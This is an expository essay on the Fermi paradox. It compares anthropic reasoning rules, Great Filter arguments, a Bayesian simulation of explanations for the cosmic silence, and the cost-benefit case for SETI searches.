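Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, argues for "radical mundanity", the view that the least extreme explanation is probably right. He assumes that technology levels off not far above ours, well short of Dyson spheres, and that the Galaxy has a modest number of civilisations. Powerful beacons would cost too much to run for millions of years. Probes might be feasible, but civilisations would lose interest after finding that their neighbours were all much alike, and might also fear that the probes would become dangerous.

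His estimate of about 100,000 civilisations is roughly the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between one and the ten billion or so stars that are not red dwarfs. In effect, he takes the middle of a log-uniform prior and rules out our being alone because that would make us special. The silence can then support his estimate over other views with many civilisations, but not over an empty galaxy, which predicts the silence at least as well.

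Corbet's illustrative model also implies more visits than he seems to want. Each civilisation explores until it has met 100 others, which takes about two million years at a thousandth of the speed of light and covers 0.1% of the Galaxy. If 100,000 civilisations each do this, an average location will be explored by 100 of them. Their probes would have had to pass through our neighbourhood without settling or leaving anything we have noticed.

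Corbet suggests that civilisations might detect each other's radio leakage first and never send probes. He admits that the weakest part of his proposal may be that it needs every civilisation to stop exploring or never want self-replicating probes. A limit on technology would apply to all of them, but they might not all get bored. The proposal is still testable, since a confirmed beacon, Dyson sphere or alien artefact in the Solar System would refute it.

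### Removing one explanation

In October 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, combined these kinds of evidence in a simulation for the management professor Ethan Mollick. *Where is everybody?* (2026), which shares its title with Jones's report, describes two million simulated universes with different values for the unknowns. Claude sorted the universes into seven explanations and kept the universes that fitted the timing of life on Earth and the three kinds of silence. The third column of the table leaves out "here, and obvious" and divides each remaining figure by 0.64, their total.

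| Explanation | Before the evidence | Before, rescaled without "obvious" | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one else in the visible universe | 26% | 41% | 39% |
| No one else in the Milky Way | 21% | 33% | 33% |
| Spreading, but not here yet | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| They never left home | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Here, but hard to spot | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Here, and hiding | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Here, and obvious | 36% | 0 | Under 1% |

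The first two rows together give the probability that we are alone in the Milky Way, which rises from 47% to 73%. The simulation has almost the same effect as ruling out one explanation. The other six had a combined prior probability of 64%, and 47 divided by 64 is 73%. These six predict the evidence about equally well, so the Bayes factors between them are close to 1 and their proportions hardly change.

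The starting assumptions, which Claude describes as leaning towards an empty galaxy, include a 15% chance of a barrier that stops every civilisation from expanding. In 400 reruns with randomly varied assumptions, the probability that we are alone was typically 56%, and 90% of the results were between 26% and 78%. With the assumptions behind other well-known views, the probability ranged from 13% to 94%. All these figures take our existence as given, and treating it differently would change them greatly.

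A range this wide can arise solely from how people divide their prior probability among the explanations. Suppose two people both give 36% to obvious settlement, and the same evidence then rules it out for both. The first had given 60% to being alone and 4% to everything else, so their probability of being alone rises to about 94%. The second had given 8% to being alone and 56% to everything else, so theirs rises to only about 13%.

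The result also depends on the likelihood, because we have to judge which settlements we could not have missed. If we move 20 percentage points from "here, and obvious" to "here, but hard to spot", removing the obvious cases leaves 84%, and the probability that we are alone is 47/84, or 56%, instead of 73%. The extreme case is settlers who hide. Crawford discusses the "zoo hypothesis", in which other civilisations deliberately avoid contact with us. It predicts the silence perfectly, so only a low prior can keep it improbable. Crawford doubts that many civilisations would all obey the same rules.

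The absence of visible civilisations rules out obvious settlement of the Milky Way under every prior considered here, because such settlement would be practically impossible to miss. Searches also rule out a Galaxy where very powerful, continuous transmitters of the kind they could detect are common, and a universe where many galaxies convert a large share of their starlight into room-temperature waste heat. These results don't limit the number of civilisations that stay near their own stars and transmit no more than we do. Our searches so far would probably have found nothing whether the Galaxy had none of these civilisations or 100,000.

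## What does our own existence tell us?

The simulation's figures took our existence as given. People draw incompatible conclusions from the fact that we exist, and Lacki traces the dispute to two principles. According to the Copernican principle, we should assume that our circumstances are ordinary, so a universe that produced us has probably produced many others like us. According to the anthropic principle, observers find themselves wherever observers arise, so our existence shows only that the probability of intelligent life isn't zero.

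The conclusions differ because the evidence can be described in several ways. "Somebody exists", "a random observer would find what I find" and "I exist" are all true, but their probabilities depend on the number of civilisations in different ways. Each description therefore gives a different likelihood, which leads to a different rule.

### Three rules

Under the *no-information rule*, our existence is no evidence of how common life is, provided that somebody would have existed somewhere. The reason is the selection effect in the example of the sleeper and the urn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) adds in *Anthropic Bias* that if we could ask every intelligent being in the cosmos by telepathy whether intelligence had evolved on its planet, they would all say yes, and we would still not know how easily it evolves. Häggström and Verendel left our existence out of their model of the silence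 for this reason, though they added that "the jury is still out".

The *self-sampling assumption*, which Bostrom proposed in the 1990s, is that we should each reason as if we were a random member of our *reference class*, the set of actual observers, past, present or future, whom we count as comparable to ourselves. In a blog post, *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), Häggström explains that a person starts with a prior about what the world is like, ignoring their own existence, and then updates on being this particular observer at this place and time. The assumption doesn't require a real process that places observers in time at random, as Bostrom and Ćirković point out in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003).

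Under the *self-indication assumption*, the fact that I exist makes worlds with more observers more probable. In its usual form, the boost is proportional to the number of observers, $n$:

$$P(n \text{ observers} \mid \text{I exist}) \propto n \times P(n \text{ observers})$$

Bostrom and Ćirković reject the self-indication assumption. The physicist Ken Olum defended it in 2002, and Adelstein (2024) defends it in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*.

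### One civilisation or 1,000

Suppose the world contains either one civilisation ("empty") or 1,000 ("crowded"), both cases are equally likely beforehand, and all civilisations have the same population. Under the no-information rule, the probability of the crowded world stays at 50%, because somebody exists in either case.

Self-sampling gives the same answer here, as Brewer and colleagues explain. Let $M$ be the number of observers and $\varepsilon$ the tiny chance that a given observer has exactly your memories. The chance that somebody has them is about $\varepsilon M$, and the chance that a random draw then picks that person is $1/M$. The product is about $\varepsilon$ whatever $M$ is, so the evidence favours neither world.

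The result would be different if you knew your civilisation's place in the order in which civilisations arose. A random observer would belong to the first civilisation with probability 1 in the empty world and 1/1,000 in the crowded one, so if you knew yours was the first, self-sampling would favour the empty world by 1,000 to 1.

Self-indication favours the crowded world by 1,000 to 1, because that world has 1,000 times as many observers. The silence then shifts the odds towards the empty world. Under the invented likelihoods from the example of the two astronomers, each civilisation in the crowded world has a 1% chance of seeing no sign of the others, while silence is certain in the empty world.

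| Rule | Chance of the crowded world, given that we exist | The same chance, given the silence as well |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 1% |
| Self-sampling | 50% | 1% |
| Self-indication | 99.9% | 91% |

Self-indication in effect compares how many civilisations in each world would see what we see. The crowded world has ten on average and the empty world has one, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the crowded world. They would return to even only if the probability of silence in the crowded world were one in 1,000.

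The two answers, 1% and 91%, come from counting different things. Imagine 500 empty worlds and 500 crowded ones. If we follow one chosen civilisation in each world, it sees silence in all 500 empty worlds and in about five crowded ones, so about 1% of the worlds where it sees silence are crowded. If we instead count every civilisation that sees silence, we find 500 in the empty worlds and about 5,000 in the crowded ones, so 91% are in crowded worlds.

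If all 1,000 worlds existed, for instance as galaxies in one universe, self-sampling would also give 91%, because most of the observers who see silence would live in crowded galaxies. Self-sampling and self-indication disagree only when one world is real and the other is merely possible. This applies to the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, if that chance is the same in every galaxy, because a person who doesn't know whether it is one in a thousand or one in $10^{30}$ doesn't know which kind of universe is real.

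### A rule that overrides the prior

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of prior. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. They first apply a rule that the statistician Radford Neal proposed in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Under this rule, Alice's evidence is that somebody with exactly her memories exists somewhere. This is more probable if more planets are inhabited, so the rule works like self-indication here.

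The likelihood is proportional to the chance of life, and the density of a log-uniform prior is proportional to one divided by that chance, so the two cancel and leave a uniform distribution. Alice, who has never seen the sky, becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in 1,000. Brewer and colleagues consider this absurd and avoid it by adding the random draw from the self-sampling assumption. Her existence then rules out only universes that would probably have no observers.

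The same cancellation would settle the dispute between the three astronomers who used log-uniform priors with different lower bounds for $p$, the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilisation. After searches had excluded every $p$ above $10^{-4}$, they gave probabilities of 25%, 62.5% and 94% that $p$ was below $10^{-10}$. If they all adopted self-indication, each would lower that probability to about one in a million and be 90% sure that $p$ lay between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, just below the range the searches had excluded. The lower bound would hardly matter, but only because self-indication had given them all nearly the same uniform distribution.

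Claude's simulation uses a fuller model. When only the rule changes, the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way is 73% under the no-information rule, 54% under self-sampling and less than 1% under self-indication. No other assumption in the simulation changes the result as much.

Self-sampling also raises the chance that other civilisations exist but never left home, from 16% to 45%. Olum's calculation in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004) suggests why. A civilisation that settled a billion planets, with ten billion people on each, would have a billion times our population. Even if only one civilisation in ten did this, a random observer would have about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of belonging to a small civilisation like ours.

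Under self-sampling, the fact that we live on a single planet is therefore strong evidence against any world in which some civilisations spread widely. This includes worlds where we are alone in our Galaxy but others have spread through distant galaxies. If a barrier keeps every civilisation at home, our situation is typical. Olum thought that either almost no civilisations grow large, for reasons nobody understands, or this way of reasoning is flawed, so he did not conclude that such a barrier exists.

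### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication is a story set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the options to two equally plausible theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher says it is unnecessary because, by self-indication, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this conclusion as close to a *reductio ad absurdum*.

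Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories had equal prior probabilities, but suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior probability the larger the universe it implies. He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to return ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, and they would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so their trust must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises.

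Bostrom and Ćirković reply with another story, in which both theories imply the same enormous universe but one has a trillion times as many observers, so penalizing a theory for the size of its universe no longer helps. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand that the theory with more observers is true, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but the trillionfold difference in observers outweighs that, so the philosopher still gives the other theory one chance in a million and bets again.

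This version closely resembles the Fermi paradox, where people roughly agree on the number of planets but disagree about how many are inhabited. An astronomer who relies on self-indication to conclude that the Galaxy is crowded is in the philosopher's position. The story shows how extreme the rule is, but it does not show that the rule is mistaken. It assumes an outcome that the philosopher considers a one-in-a-trillion accident, and any way of reasoning looks foolish if we assume that such an accident has happened.

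Adelstein defends the philosopher's reasoning as an ordinary use of evidence. Suppose that out of an unimaginably large number of eggs, either all hatch into people or only a few million do. If you came from one of the eggs, it seems reasonable to think they all hatched. Adelstein adds that self-sampling can be presumptuous too. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us had existed, a philosopher who relies on self-sampling would have to doubt the finding, because it would be improbable for us to come so late.

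He also argues that nobody should be certain of self-indication, given how much philosophers disagree, so even its supporters should take experiments seriously. Because of this uncertainty, an answer to the Fermi paradox also depends on how much prior weight a person gives each rule. For example, a person who gave the three rules equal weight and averaged the simulation's results would put the chance that we are alone at between 42% and 43%.

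Adelstein partly acknowledges a further difficulty with self-indication. It favours the largest universe under consideration, which he accepts would contain infinitely many people. But an infinite universe has infinitely many observers whether civilisations are common or rare, so the total number of observers can't favour either view. To reach the simulation's figure of less than 1%, a supporter must compare finite numbers of observers, or at least their densities.

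### Who counts as an observer?

The main objection to self-sampling is that the answer can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In the example with 1,000 civilisations, suppose the reference class includes only observers who see a silent sky. The crowded world almost certainly has some such observers, and by definition they all see silence. The silence is then no evidence against the crowded world, so its probability stays at 50% instead of falling to 1%.

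Olum argues against such a narrow class with the example of the Higgs particle, which physicists had not yet found when he was writing. Even if the particle were easy to produce, some civilisations would fail to detect it through bad luck. If we compared ourselves only with civilisations that had failed to detect it, we could never learn anything from our own failure.

Another choice is whether to count people or civilisations. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin proposed that we should expect to be in a typical civilisation, which would remove Olum's puzzle about our small population. Olum objects with an analogy. Someone invited to join an experiment in which half the groups have ten members and half have 1,000 should expect to be in a large group, because 99% of the participants are. Brewer and colleagues also count individuals, since it is individuals who have memories and reason from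 them.

Their reply to the wider objection is that the choice of class makes no difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose that Alice knows she was born in Wales and wants to estimate what share of British people are Welsh. The share of the world's people who are Welsh is

$$\frac{\text{Welsh}}{\text{World}} = \frac{\text{British}}{\text{World}} \times \frac{\text{Welsh}}{\text{British}}$$

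If Alice compares herself with everyone in Britain, her likelihood is proportional to the last fraction, the Welsh share of Britain. If she compares herself with everyone in the world, it is proportional to the whole product, which includes that fraction. Both comparisons therefore give her the same evidence about the Welsh share, unless she believes it is related to Britain's share of the world. But if she compared herself only with other Welsh people, she would learn nothing about the Welsh share.

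This is a good reply to the example of the silent sky. A class that contains only observers who see silence is too small for working out how many civilisations see it, so the answer of 1% stands. The reply is less helpful when it is unclear what counts as an observer. Olum mentions that an advanced civilisation might consist of a single individual, or one on each planet. Someone who expects this has much less reason to be surprised that we belong to a small civilisation.

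Bostrom and Ćirković instead let the reference class vary from moment to moment with a person's situation and knowledge. The result then depends on the person's prior beliefs about who and when they might be. On this view, choosing a reference class involves the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior for the origin of life.

### Is life on Earth old evidence?

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that our existence supports the view that life begins easily. He disputes an argument by Brandon Carter, who reasoned that life on Earth exists whether its origin was easy or hard, and so gave the evidence a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. This makes the Bayes factor 1, which means our existence favors neither hypothesis.

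Whitmire objects that the evidence has a probability of 1 only because we already know it. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that if known facts always had a probability of 1, they could never support a theory. Yet physicists took a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit as support for Einstein's theory of gravity. Similarly, when a coin has landed heads three times, we judge whether it is fair by asking how probable that result was before the tosses. Whitmire proposes to treat life on Earth in the same way, by asking how probable it was before it began.

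To estimate the two probabilities, Whitmire assumes, as Carter did in his argument about intelligence, that two unrelated times are unlikely to be within a factor of ten of each other. Here the times are how long life takes to begin and how long a planet stays habitable. As a check, he compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the length of the Earth's year and found only 38 within a factor of ten of it. Life should therefore begin either much faster than planets become uninhabitable ("easy") or much more slowly ("hard"). Before life began, the chance that it would arise on Earth was close to 1 if its origin is easy and less than 1/10 if it is hard. The Bayes factor in favor of "easy" is therefore more than 10, and at even prior odds the probability of "easy" is more than 91%.

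Whitmire is right that knowing a fact doesn't make its likelihood 1, but Carter's conclusion doesn't depend on that mistake. Somebody who tosses a coin three times sees the result whatever it is. Suppose instead that 1,000 sleeping people each have a coin tossed for them three times, and only those who get three heads wake up. Before the tosses, it is almost certain that somebody will wake to three heads, whether the coins are fair or biased towards heads. Judging the evidence in advance therefore doesn't remove the selection effect.

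The main question is whether the evidence is that life arose on *this* planet or that it arose on some planet. Bostrom notes that several philosophers prefer the first description, but he defends the second. Suppose that $N$ planets could have produced observers, and that each had a 1/10 chance of doing so if life is hard and was certain to if it is easy. Under the no-information rule, the relevant probability is that at least one planet produced observers, which is $1-0.9^N$ if life is hard.

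| Planets that could have produced observers | Chance of at least one success if life is hard | Bayes factor for "easy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1.00003 |

Whitmire's factor of 10 is correct under this rule only if Earth was the only chance for life. Under self-indication it is correct for any number of planets, because there would be ten times as many inhabited planets if life were easy. His argument therefore gives the same result as self-indication. Whitmire mentions self-indication separately, as a controversial further reason to favour "easy", but using both would count our existence twice.

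Whitmire's most persuasive analogy concerns conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If half of couples use it, your existence makes it about 99% probable that your parents did not. This is convincing because both kinds of couple exist and most children come from couples who don't use contraception, so self-sampling gives the same answer as self-indication. The analogy does not carry over to the origin of life, because Whitmire's argument assumes that life starts easily on all Earth-like planets or with difficulty on all of them.

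Whitmire also accepts that the *early* start of life cannot by itself show that life begins easily, because observers might need an early start. But before life began, an early start was also much more probable if life begins easily. If judging the evidence in advance removed the selection effect from the existence of life, it would also remove that effect from the early start.

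## What follows for humanity's future, and how much of it comes from the prior?

If life rarely begins, humanity has already passed the hardest step and may have a long future. If life and intelligence are common but civilisations soon destroy themselves, we will probably do the same. Both explanations fit our failure to detect other civilisations, so a person's prior affects what they expect to happen to humanity as well as what they expect astronomers to find.

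### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly spreads across the universe:

1. A suitable star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Our present stage
9. Expansion through space

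Life does not seem to have completed this path around any of the roughly $10^{21}$ stars we can see. Hanson calls whatever stops it the Great Filter. The filter may be one nearly impossible step or several difficult ones, but the chance of passing all the steps must be about $10^{-21}$ or less per star.

The more likely we think civilisations like ours are to arise, the more reason the silence therefore gives us to doubt that ours will expand. If the chance that a star produces such a civilisation is $10^{-21}$, the silence puts no limit on what that civilisation can do next. If the chance is one in a million, fewer than about one such civilisation in $10^{15}$ can go on to expand. Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in the biological steps. In one illustration, he spreads it evenly over eleven steps, including our survival, which gives each step about a 1% chance of being passed.

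### Why life on Mars might be bad news

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that space probes will find Mars completely sterile. His argument has seven steps:

1. The observable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars, many with Earth-like planets, yet we see no other civilisation.
2. If advanced civilisations were at all common, at least one would have spread far enough for us to notice.
3. At least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable.
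4. The improbable step lies before our present stage, after it, or both.
5. If life began independently on Mars, it began twice around one star, so its origin is probably not the improbable step.
6. With an early candidate gone, the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us.
7. We have no reason to think ourselves luckier than other civilisations at our stage, so we should then expect to fail as they did.

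More complex fossils would be worse news, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. A fossil vertebrate would mean that hardly any of the filter is in our past.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. If interstellar travel is impossible in practice, the filter lies ahead of us but is harmless, since civilisations could survive for billions of years around their own stars. The fifth step fails if rocks carried life between Mars and Earth.

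A lethal filter would also have to destroy almost every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99% of 10,000 civilisations destroyed themselves, a hundred would remain. Bostrom rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes for this reason, and suspects a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes slow depopulation instead, but that would have to happen to almost every intelligent species, whatever its biology.

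### What three priors imply

In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Häggström and Verendel tested Bostrom's argument with three unknown probabilities. A suitable planet develops primitive life with probability $r$. Primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours with probability $s$, and such a civilisation becomes visible across the observable universe with probability $q$. They treat the silence as $N$ independent trials, one per suitable planet, that all failed:

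$$P(\text{silence} \mid r,s,q) = (1-rsq)^N$$

Finding primitive life on one planet multiplies this likelihood by $r$, and finding a civilisation at our level multiplies it by $rs$. The average of $q$ is then an estimate of our own chance of becoming a spacefaring civilisation. The table applies their method with $N = 10^{22}$ and a minimum of $10^{-100}$ for the log-uniform priors.

| Prior | Average $q$ before the evidence | After the silence | If we also find primitive life | If we instead find a civilisation like ours |
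|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 50% | 3.8% | 2.0% | $1 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% | $7 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| Log-uniform, with $r=s=q$ | 0.43% | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |

In the first two rows, finding life lowers our prospects, as Bostrom argued. Finding primitive life lowers them only modestly, because $s$ could still be tiny. Finding a civilisation like ours would lower them far more, because only $q$ could then explain the silence.

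Under the third prior, a universe may be generally favourable or generally hostile to complexity. Finding life would then suggest that ours is one of the more favourable ones, and the average $q$ would rise about 120-fold. Häggström and Verendel consider this prior too extreme to be a good choice, but it can reverse the conclusion even for someone who gives it only as much weight as the second prior. That person's average $q$ is 0.22% after accounting for the silence. Finding primitive life would raise it to 0.35%, because the discovery would practically rule out the third prior, under which life should be extremely rare. The discovery that Bostrom considers bad news would therefore be good news for this person, and for anyone who initially gave the third prior more than about a 19% chance of being right.

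The evidence gives a strong reason to reject the uniform prior. Under that prior, the silence had a probability of about $10^{-19}$, compared with more than 90% under each of the other two. But we cannot tell from the silence whether the three probabilities are correlated, and that determines whether finding life on Mars would be good or bad news.

### Why the widest prior absorbs the update

Sandberg and colleagues asked what the silence alone implies for each factor in the Drake equation. They concluded that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

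Suppose the Galaxy has ten billion habitable planets. Let $p$ be the chance that any given one produces a civilisation like ours, and $q$ the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible throughout the Galaxy. Suppose also that the silence rules out every combination with $pq$ above $10^{-10}$ and fits all the others equally well. The priors on $p$ and $q$ are both log-uniform with a maximum of 1, and "typical" means the average on a logarithmic scale.

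| Width of the prior on $p$ | Width of the prior on $q$ | Fall in the typical $p$ | Fall in the typical $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 orders of magnitude | 4 | 9,500-fold | 9% |
| 8 | 8 | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| 4 | 40 | 9% | 9,500-fold |

The evidence is the same in every row. In the top row, three-quarters of the prior on $p$ lies below $10^{-10}$, where silence is unsurprising whatever the value of $q$, so observing silence hardly changes the estimate of $q$. Someone more uncertain about our future than about the origin of life would reach the opposite conclusion.

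Sandberg and colleagues were far more uncertain about the origin of life than about how long civilisations last. Depending on the type of evidence, the median of $f_l$, the fraction of suitable planets with life, fell by a factor of between 7 and about $10^{37}$. The median of $L$, the lifetime of a civilisation, fell by at most a factor of about 2. The table gives three of their results and the share of the original prior that lay below each new median.

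| Evidence | Median $f_l$ | Share of prior below it | Median $L$ (years) | Share of prior below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 0.09 | 49% | 860,000 | 49% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs | 0.000003 | 46% | 450,000 | 46% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ | 23% | 1,000,000 | 50% |

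In the two middle rows, the silence lowers both medians by the same number of percentiles of their priors. It mainly excludes cases in which $f_l$ and $L$ are both high, so it removes about the same amount of probability from the upper half of each prior. But the prior for $f_l$ is much wider. Near the median, one percentile covers more than an order of magnitude of $f_l$ and less than a tenth of an order of magnitude of $L$. The same shift therefore lowers the median of $f_l$ by a factor of 200,000 and the median of $L$ by a factor of about two.

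The last row is weaker evidence about our future than it looks. Its formula depends on $N/L$, the rate at which new civilisations appear, and $N$ is proportional to $L$, so the lifetime cancels out. The formula does not account for civilisations that die out before they can travel. The unchanged median of $L$ is therefore no evidence against a filter ahead of us.

Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past factors were less than seven orders of magnitude, or if $f_c$, the fraction of civilisations that become detectable, were radically uncertain. They also warn that a filter in the past would not make us safe.

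Their result is compatible with Bostrom's argument, because he considers what would happen if we also found life. In the top row of the two-factor example, suppose biologists discovered that $p$ is at least $10^{-8}$. The silence would then require $q$ to be below 1%, and its typical value would fall a further 20-fold.

### A gloomier result from self-indication

Toby Ord, one of Sandberg's co-authors, and the physicist Jay Olson reached a more worrying conclusion by using the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with many observers in our position. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses a log-uniform prior for how often civilisations like ours appear. Many such civilisations can exist only if the fraction that expand, $q$, is small, since those that expand would fill the space where others might have arisen. Applying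 the self-indication assumption therefore divides the prior probability of each value of $q$ by $q$. Someone who had thought $q$ was equally likely to be 50% or 0.5% would become 99% sure that it was 0.5%.

Only our own successful expansion would reverse this change, not a survey that found no expanding civilisations. We also cannot attribute the whole change to harmless causes, such as a lack of interest in travel, because the calculation raises the estimate of every independent risk that all civilisations face.

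The same reasoning leads to a prediction about spacecraft. If expansion is slow, more of the universe stays empty for civilisations like ours, so self-indication also divides the prior probability of each maximum speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who initially thought 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should be 99.9% sure of the slower one. Olson and Ord therefore suggest a test. If very fast interstellar craft begin to look practical, that would discredit their pessimism about our survival too.

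### Choosing without agreeing on a prior

People who disagree about the filter can still support the same action if it does well under all the plausible priors. Precautions against human extinction are a good candidate, because we may have an enormous future to protect if the filter is behind us, and the danger is greater than it looks if the filter is ahead. Hanson suggests protecting ecosystems, being careful with physics experiments that might destroy the world, and building refuges where some people could survive a disaster.

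The case for taking the obvious precautions is weaker if the filter is ahead, because most of the civilisations that failed presumably took them too. But the reasons for preventing nuclear war come mainly from what we know about nuclear weapons and do not depend on beliefs about aliens.

Searching for other civilisations can pass the same test. The three astronomers with different lower bounds for $p$ had priors that still covered 8, 16 and 96 orders of magnitude below $10^{-4}$ after the earlier searches. Suppose a new search would cost \$10 million, and would certainly succeed if $p$ were between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ but would fail if $p$ were lower. It covers one of the remaining orders of magnitude, so its chance of success is 1 in 8, 1 in 16 or 1 in 96, depending on the prior.

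| Lower bound of the prior | Chance that the new search succeeds | Value of a detection at which the search breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | 12.5% | \$80 million |
| $10^{-20}$ | 6.3% | \$160 million |
| $10^{-100}$ | 1.0% | \$960 million |

The astronomers' median estimates of the number of civilisations differ by 44 orders of magnitude, but their estimates of the search's chance of success differ only twelvefold. All three should fund the search if they think a detection is worth a billion dollars. They would no longer agree if the search cost a hundred times as much, or if one astronomer's prior extended down to Lacki's $10^{-10^{122}}$.

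Cheap searches therefore need only a small chance of success to be worthwhile. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) describes a similar argument for giving them priority even when the target seems implausible. A search is an even safer choice if it follows Freeman Dyson's rule, cited in *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), that every search should be planned to give interesting results even if it finds no aliens. For example, astronomers can also use a survey of galaxies for waste heat to study dust and star formation.

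Public funding is far below the level in the example. NASA's SETI programme had about \$10 million a year when it ended in 1993, according to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030*. Margot (2026) calculates in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that NASA awarded \$4.2 million for technosignature research between 1994 and 2024, or less than \$150,000 a year. By comparison, Mars Sample Return and the Habitable Worlds Observatory, two missions that could find signs of life, are each estimated to cost about \$10 billion.

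Margot argues that radio searches can reach more than a billion times as many targets as planned searches for simple life. Most of those targets may have no transmitter, so radio searches are not necessarily more likely to succeed. Margot's search could detect a transmitter at the centre of the Galaxy only if the transmitter were at least 4,130 times as powerful as the Arecibo radar.

Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Relative Likelihood of Success*, estimated how many technological civilisations we could detect for each world with detectable simple life. Both simple life and civilisations require life to begin, so $f_l$ cancels out of the ratio, and people who disagree about the origin of life can still agree on how to divide funding between the searches for each. With $f_i$ at 0.1 and civilisations lasting 10,000 years, the ratio was about 0.02. They suggested spending at least \$10 million a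 year on SETI, provided that civilisations last more than a thousand years on average.

The ratio still depends on the prior for intelligence, and falls to two in a billion if $f_i$ is $10^{-8}$. We also can't use it to judge whether either search is worthwhile. If life arises on fewer than about one habitable planet in 100,000, there is probably none around the 30,000 or so stars that Lingam and Loeb considered within reach of the James Webb Space Telescope.

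Searching for life and technology together would help most in locating the filter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) estimates that astronomers would need to examine about 50 habitable planets if life and technology are both common, 100 if only life is common, and 3,000 if both are rare. The largest space telescope considered in the paper could study about 60 rocky planets in habitable zones.

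Haqq-Misra and his co-authors would welcome the discovery of many technological planets, because it would show that civilisations can survive an early period of high energy use. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) argues that finding any civilisation not visible on an astronomical scale would be bad news. The two judgements concern different hopes, since a galaxy full of ancient civilisations that never left home would be encouraging for our survival but discouraging for our chances of spreading to other stars.

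## Can astronomers with the same evidence reasonably disagree?

People who disagree about whether we are alone can support the same searches, but at most one of their answers is right. If they all have the same evidence, it seems that some of them must be reasoning badly, though philosophers disagree about whether that follows.

### What the experts believe

In 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed researchers to ask whether they agreed that life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe (*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, 2025). Of the 1,176 astrobiologists contacted, 521 replied. Of those, 86.6% agreed, fewer than 2% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Among 534 scientists in other fields, 88.4% agreed.

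Separate surveys, sent only to astrobiologists, asked about more advanced life. Agreement fell to 67.4% for organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria, and to 58.2% for organisms with cognitive abilities at least comparable to ours. On the second question, 10.2% disagreed and nearly a third were neutral. One popular account, *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here’s what convinced them* (Hughes, 2026), gives 58.2% as the figure for "complex or intelligent life", although it came from the question about intelligent life alone.

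These results have little bearing on the Fermi paradox because the statements concern the whole universe. Vickers, in *Do aliens exist?*, imagines a pessimist who thinks life has a one-in-$10^{18}$ chance of starting on any given habitable world. If the universe has $10^{20}$ such worlds, about 100 should have life, so this pessimist should agree with the statement too. Yet in a galaxy with ten billion habitable planets, the same pessimist would expect only $10^{-8}$ inhabited ones. With $10^{20}$ worlds, anyone who puts the chance above about $7 \times 10^{-21}$ should agree, so the estimates of people who agree could span 20 orders of magnitude.

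In an infinite universe, any chance of life above zero is enough for it to exist elsewhere. Lacki, whose preferred prior gives only an 18% chance of other intelligent life in the observable universe, writes that in the wider universe "of course we are not alone". Vickers suggests that 86.6% agreement may therefore be a surprisingly weak consensus. Excluding the 60 neutral votes, agreement would be 97.8%.

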